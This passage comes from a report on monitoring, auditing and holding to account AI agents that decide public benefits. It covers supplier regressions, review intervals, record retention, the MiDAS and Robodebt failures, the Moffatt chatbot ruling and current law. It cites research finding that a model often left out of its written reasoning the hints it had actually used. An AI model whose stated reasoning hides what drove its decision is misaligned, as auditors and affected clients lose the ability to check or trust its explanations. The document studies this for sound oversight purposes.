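Anthropic had a second episode of declining performance in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions to its coding tool, Claude Code, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the models.

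| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Why the company did not catch it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | Its tests showed only a slight loss of quality |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | It struck only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and unrelated changes hid it from staff |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | Weeks of testing showed no loss |

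The company began to investigate in early March, but neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. When it later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, it found that the instruction about short answers had lowered performance on one test by 3%. The company has promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. In 2025 it had promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, but that commitment did not prevent the second episode.

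These changes affected developers who used Anthropic's kit for building agents, but not those who called the models directly. An office therefore needs to know which layers of the supplier's software its agent depends on. The deletion bug is especially relevant to casework, where a client may leave for two hours to find a payslip. A test set in which every simulated client replies immediately would not have revealed it, so some test conversations should include long pauses.

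A supplier's public notices can also signal a change in performance. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation of a potential problem with GPT-6.1 Sol. The first notice did not specify whether the model's answers were worse or only slower. An office that uses the affected model could rerun its fixed cases on the day such a notice appears.

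### NIST's six categories of monitoring

Error rates and test scores cover only part of what can go wrong with an agent in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). This report adds the examples from the benefits office.

| Category | What it measures | Example in the benefits office |
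|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of wrong payments |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Failed payroll lookups |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's dealings with it | Whether clients understand their letters |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Attempts to get past the identity check |
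| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Notices sent before a payment is cut |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Whether fewer eligible people apply |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A fraudster who gets past the identity check causes a security failure, and the exchange may also break a privacy rule. The list is most useful to an office for finding categories it does not monitor at all. An office that tracked only wrong payments would find four or five.

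The report draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It counts over 250 participants in total, though the attendance it lists for the three workshops adds up to 216. The researchers took near-verbatim notes of the participants' remarks, then sorted the remarks and passages from the papers into themes. The report provides good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not test any monitoring method or show how common each difficulty is.

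Participants reported difficulty detecting drift, a lack of reliable reference data, and a need for baselines and for thresholds that trigger action. A control chart supplies a threshold, but only if the office already pays people to determine the correct answers in a sample of cases.

Rao and colleagues leave several questions open. Participants asked how often to monitor, whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events, and what should prompt a new evaluation. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants also asked which measures can carry over from testing to live use, and how to combine automated monitoring with human checks.

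### How often to review

No single interval suits every institution, but an office can work out a reasonable one from its case volume and the harm that an error does. Frequent reviews cost more, while infrequent ones let a fault do damage for longer. Let *R* be the cost of one review, λ the average number of new faults per week, *D* the harm that a fault causes each week until someone finds it, and *T* the number of weeks between reviews. If each review finds any fault that is present, a fault lasts *T*/2 weeks on average, so the total cost per week is

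*R*/*T* + λ × *D* × *T*/2.

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*R*/(λ*D*)).

Suppose the office wants to catch faults that raise the error rate by two percentage points. If such a fault causes 39 extra wrong payments a week, with an average harm of £150 each, *D* is about £5,900 a week. If these faults appear twice a year, and a review large enough to reveal one costs £9,000, the best interval between reviews is about nine weeks. An office with a quarter of the cases should wait twice as long. If each error in the first office did 16 times as much harm, its interval would shrink to just over two weeks.

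The inputs are rough guesses, especially the frequency of faults, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. If faults are four times as frequent as the office assumed, the right interval is half as long as the one it calculated.

By the same formula, an office should rerun fixed tests much more often than it does large reviews. If a rerun costs £50 and can reveal the same faults, the best interval is about five days. Large reviews can then be less frequent, because they need to catch only the faults that the tests miss, which are rarer.

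Tests should run on a schedule, and also when the agent is updated, when a rule change is coming, or when several people complain about the same thing. Periodic tests would catch some harms too late, however often they ran, so the separate scan of messages for signs of danger has to run all the time.

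## Records, audits and who answers for errors

When a test, chart or complaint points to a wrong decision, someone has to work out how the agent reached it and correct it. Both tasks depend on what the office recorded at the time. The person doing them may be an auditor or judge who has never seen the system and has no reason to trust the office's account.

### What the record has to hold

| Item | What the office keeps | What an outsider can check |
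|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Documents and messages as they stood on the day, with dates of receipt | Whether the evidence supported the decision |
| Rules | The version of the law and the manual that applied to the period | Whether the agent used an old earnings limit |
| Software | The exact model version, settings and instructions | Whether a new release caused the error |
| Tool calls | Each call with its values, result and time | Whether the agent misread a figure or received a wrong one |
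| Messages | The text the client received and proof of delivery | Whether she learned the reasons and how to appeal |
| Human actions | Who opened, changed or approved the case, when, and what the screen showed | Whether a caseworker had the facts in front of her |
| Reasons | The facts and the rule on which the decision rests | Whether those facts are in the file and the rule fits them |

Links to the current file or the current manual are not enough, because both will have changed by the time anyone looks.

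An office that keeps only a case's inputs to save storage can't later establish what the agent did by rerunning the case. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by then, and even the same version may give a different answer on a second run. A rerun can still suggest why an error happened.

### Why the agent's own explanation is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text can leave out something that changed the decision, even when it reads fluently. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. Some suppliers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the office may not have the full text to store.

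The written reasons are still worth keeping because reviewers can use them to check whether a decision is justified. If the agent writes that it reduced a payment because income rose to £1,300, a reviewer can check the figure against the payslip and the rule against the manual. If both are right, the decision is justified, whatever happened inside the model. But an auditor who wants to know what causes the agent to refuse more claims from people who write poor English needs experiments, like the reruns with lower savings described earlier.

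### How long to keep it

A full record of a benefits case contains health details, family disputes and bank statements, and every extra year of storage increases the harm a leak could do. European data protection law forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. But deleting the record early may destroy the evidence a client needs to prove that the office was wrong.

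The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. According to the text reproduced on activemind.legal, other law, particularly data protection law, can override this requirement. Six months is short for casework. If an agent has been making the same mistake for 14 months and the office keeps traces for six, it has lost the traces from the first eight months, which would cover about 57% of the affected cases if they were spread evenly.

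The office can reduce the conflict between keeping records to trace errors and deleting personal data by keeping some parts of the record longer than others. If the agent has misread payslips, the office needs a few fields per case to find everyone affected, such as the pay period, the income entered, the rule applied and the software version. It can keep those fields for as long as clients can appeal or the office can reclaim money, and delete personal material, such as a conversation about a client's divorce, much sooner. It also has to suspend deletion for any case under appeal or investigation.

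Whether AI material at a US federal agency is a federal record depends on how it is used, according to the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Graham (2026) reported on in August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. An audit trail that an agency captures and uses in an investigation is likely to be a federal record, while a log that an employee keeps only to jog her memory probably isn't. Agencies may destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next record. If an office treated an agent's tool results as intermediary, it could destroy the only evidence of a misread figure once it had created the decision letter. The common uses listed in the guidance all involve an employee prompting an AI platform, so it is less clear how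 the rules apply to an agent that closes cases alone.

Auditors need access to sensitive files, and the rules for that are also unsettled. The US Government Accountability Office found that federal AI guidance did not clearly explain how to audit systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

### Who can review a decision, and what they can change

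| Review | Independence | Access | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal quality control | Low: reviewers usually answer to the managers whose work they check | Every case and trace | Can correct single cases if managers allow it |
| Internal audit | Moderate: reports to the head of the institution or an audit committee | Broad, including budgets and instructions | Recommends; management may decline |
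| External audit | High for a state auditor, less for a firm that the institution hires | Depends on statute or contract | Usually recommends and publishes |
| Ombudsman | High | The files behind a complaint | Usually recommends a remedy |
| Court or tribunal | High | What the parties submit or must hand over | Can overturn the decision and order payment |

No single reviewer can see all the cases, act independently of management and order a correction. Quality control staff can open every trace, but their manager may prefer not to hear about a problem. A judge can order a payment but normally sees only one client's case, after that client has found the time and money to bring it. Government auditors can examine a whole programme, but their advice can be rejected, as GAO's was at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

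Ombudsmen's decisions are not always binding. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman in England can only recommend a remedy, though councils nearly always comply. A decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service binds the bank once the customer accepts it.

When the agent runs on a supplier's model, an auditor's right to see the office's files may not extend to the supplier's servers. The office's contract should therefore give auditors access to version histories and logs. Otherwise, an auditor who suspects that an unannounced model change caused a run of errors may have to rely on the supplier's account.

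### One wrong decision, from discovery to repayment

On 5 October the benefits office's agent notices its July mistake in the file of the woman whose employer cut her hours. It tells her about the mistake and passes the case to a caseworker.

The caseworker reconstructs the July decision from the record. The payslip shows £1,200 for four weeks, and the document tool returned both the amount and the period correctly. The agent then entered £1,200 as monthly income, but the correct monthly figure is £1,300 (£1,200 × 13/12). If the claimant's benefit falls by 55p for every extra pound of income, the office overpaid her by £55 a month, or £165 from July to September.

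The log of changes shows that the office shortened the agent's instructions on 9 June, and the new wording tells the agent to enter "the pay shown on the latest payslip". This wording may have caused the error, so a technician runs the July file 20 times with each version of the instructions. The agent makes the error in one run with the old wording and 18 with the new. The office restores the old wording, moves the conversion into ordinary code, and adds the case to its fixed tests.

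Other clients are likely to have the same problem, so the office searches the roughly 34,000 cases the agent has closed since 9 June. It looks for every pay period other than a calendar month, not just four weeks, because some employers pay for five weeks at a time. Treating five weeks' pay as a month's overstates income, so those clients get too little. The search finds 610 cases. The office recalculates them and finds that 358 are wrong, with 312 clients getting too much and 46 too little. The fault raised the overall error rate by only about one percentage point, so the weekly chart could easily have missed it for months.

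The search relies on the pay period in the record, which the document tool will sometimes have misread, so reviewers also check a random 300 of the other 33,390 cases. Even if they find none with this error, up to about 330 of those cases could still have it, almost as many as the office has already found. Comparing the income the agent entered with payroll data for every case would narrow that range much more than reading a few hundred more files.

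The 46 underpaid clients should get their arrears at once, without having to apply. For the 312 others, the correction is a new decision against them, so each needs the calculation, the reasons and a chance to appeal before the office collects anything. The law may not let the office simply write off the debt. Britain's DWP can recover a Universal Credit overpayment even when its own mistake caused it, and US states must normally pursue SNAP overpayments that their own offices caused. A caseworker decides whether to waive the woman's £165 debt and, if not, how slowly to collect it. At £15 a month, she would repay it in 11 months.

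Someone who did not work on the correction should then check a sample of the 358 cases to confirm that the money moved and the letters arrived. The office should record when the error began, when it was discovered and when each client's case was put right.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

Two government systems show what happens when an office makes a similar mistake about income and nobody corrects it. Both applied fixed rules to wage records and did not use a language-model agent. Anyone who reworked a random sample of cases could easily have found their errors.

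Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records. In some cases it spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the quarter, so people appeared to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. It then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without a human decision. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

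Claimants sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that year. When it later reviewed its decisions, it found that 85% of 40,195 fully automatic findings were wrong. It also found errors in 44% of 22,589 findings that involved a person, so staff involvement did not reliably prevent errors. The gap between the two rates does not measure how much the staff helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

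People had 30 days to appeal, but that was little use to anyone who never saw the notice, so a low number of appeals was not evidence that the findings were correct. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019, and at scale from 2016. It divided a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 to get a fortnightly average. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The average is A$1,000, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. Previously, staff could ask employers for the real figures. Under Robodebt,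 the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Unlike the failure in Michigan, this one happened in full view of several reviewers:

- Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law.
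- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not find the scheme unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.
- Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averages did not prove them. The government did not appeal, which would have produced a published decision at a higher level, and continued to raise other debts in the same way.

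The tribunal could cancel a debt but could not stop the use of averaging. Officials who could have stopped it did not treat a lost case as evidence about other cases. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it gave up the practice. To avoid this failure, an institution needs a rule that every overturned decision triggers a search like the one the benefits office made after 5 October. It also needs a named official outside the programme to receive the results.

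### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An automated system can also make an error in what it tells someone. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such reduction after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt the refund.

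In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for information its chatbot gave a customer (Rivers, 2024). The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, that the company is responsible for everything on the site, and that customers do not have to check one part of it against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

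Records also mattered in this case, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A customer without a screenshot would have had to depend on the airline's own log.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development of the law. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. It also rests on negligence. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that could show careful testing might have a defence.

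A misinformed benefits client may have less legal protection than a misinformed airline passenger. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder lost six months of disability payments because he had followed a government employee's wrong advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow. An American client misinformed by an AI agent could well be in the same position, which gives public offices more reason to correct false statements before people act on them.

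### What the law requires now

Some rules bind an organisation, some bind only officials within a government, and others are only advisory. Clients can usually enforce only the rules that bind an organisation.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data in the EU | Binding and in force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of listed systems | Binding, but most apply only from 2 December 2027 |
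| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | In force as an instruction to agencies; gives the public no rights |
| Australian AI technical standard | Government agencies | Administrative standard, not legislation |

**The European Union.** Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing credit and managing employees. A benefits agent would normally be covered, while an agent that replaces lost bank cards probably would not. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their life, and the logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system. However, aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. An office could therefore keep logs for six months and still be unable to reconstruct a decision from them.

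The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the duties of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use such systems. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system. They must also monitor how it works, keep the logs, report risks and incidents, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

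Until then, data protection law provides some of the same protections. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, it requires safeguards, which usually let the client have a person reconsider the decision.

**The United States.** Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, instructs federal agencies as head of the White House budget office. This memorandum, M-25-21, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes this for decisions about benefits, whether or not a person oversees them. For such uses, agencies must:

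- test the system before deployment, by querying it and observing its outputs if they can't inspect the model
- assess its impact, with an independent reviewer from within the agency and a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor it, with periodic human review
- train its operators
- ensure human oversight
- offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

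The independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system but still works for the agency, so the review is internal. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. The memorandum doesn't directly govern state offices, which run SNAP and Medicaid.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, but the State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses.

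The memorandum was still in force in October. A presidential order of 29 September requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but they don't have to reissue older documents, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI policy uses the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI.

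That policy also forbids the department from denying benefits solely on the basis of AI output. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive even the policy's prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

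The Australian Government has added statements on agents to its AI technical standard. Agencies "must" continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment, which may include checking that it stays within its permissions. They "should" set up a central point of oversight, called a control tower, which may include audit trails. The main standard also requires agencies to test systems periodically, track drift against metrics set in advance and monitor how people and the system work together. Government guidance on that last requirement includes assessing whether human oversight is effective, which few of the other rules mention so directly.

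### Does a human signature secure accountability?

Many institutions assign responsibility by having a person approve each decision. This is meant to ensure that a named caseworker has examined the decision, could have stopped it, and will answer for it if it is wrong.

Whether a caseworker examined a case before signing it depends partly on how much time she had. Suppose three caseworkers, each with 150 working hours a month, must sign all 8,500 cases that the benefits agent would otherwise close alone each month. They have just over three minutes per case, but a proper check takes 15, so their signatures don't show that they checked the cases properly. People also tend to accept what a system proposes, even when they have time to check it.

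The US government's personnel office drew a similar distinction in an August 2026 memorandum on hiring, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. If an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis, the office generally doesn't regard the AI output as a principal basis for the decision. If the official approves the output without reviewing the record, the output counts as a principal basis and the high-impact rules apply. This is hard to enforce because the official's signature looks the same in either case. Agencies also have an incentive to claim independent review, since that frees them from the stricter rules.

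A person who signs off on a decision may not have been able to stop it. A caseworker may see the proposed payment but not the payslip it was based on. She may need her manager's permission to reject a proposal, or have a target for closed cases that she falls behind on with every rejection. If the error comes from the agent's instructions, which she can't change, it can recur in new cases even if she rejects each faulty proposal.

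The caseworker may have to answer for the error, but that may be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Disciplining a caseworker who had only three minutes would not affect the manager who set that limit. The client also doesn't need the caseworker's signature to hold the institution responsible. In *Moffatt*, the airline had to pay even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer.

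A caseworker who has the file, enough time to read it and the authority to refuse can still catch errors, explain the decision to the client and change it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart does not prove oversight, and that the evidence should be a named reviewer, her authority, the event that makes her intervene, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An office can also record how many minutes she spent on each case, which documents she opened and how many planted errors she caught.

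In the same 450 hours, the three caseworkers could properly check 1,800 cases and sign only those, instead of signing all 8,500. The manager should sign for the other 6,700, because the manager decided to let the agent close them alone and has the power to stop it.
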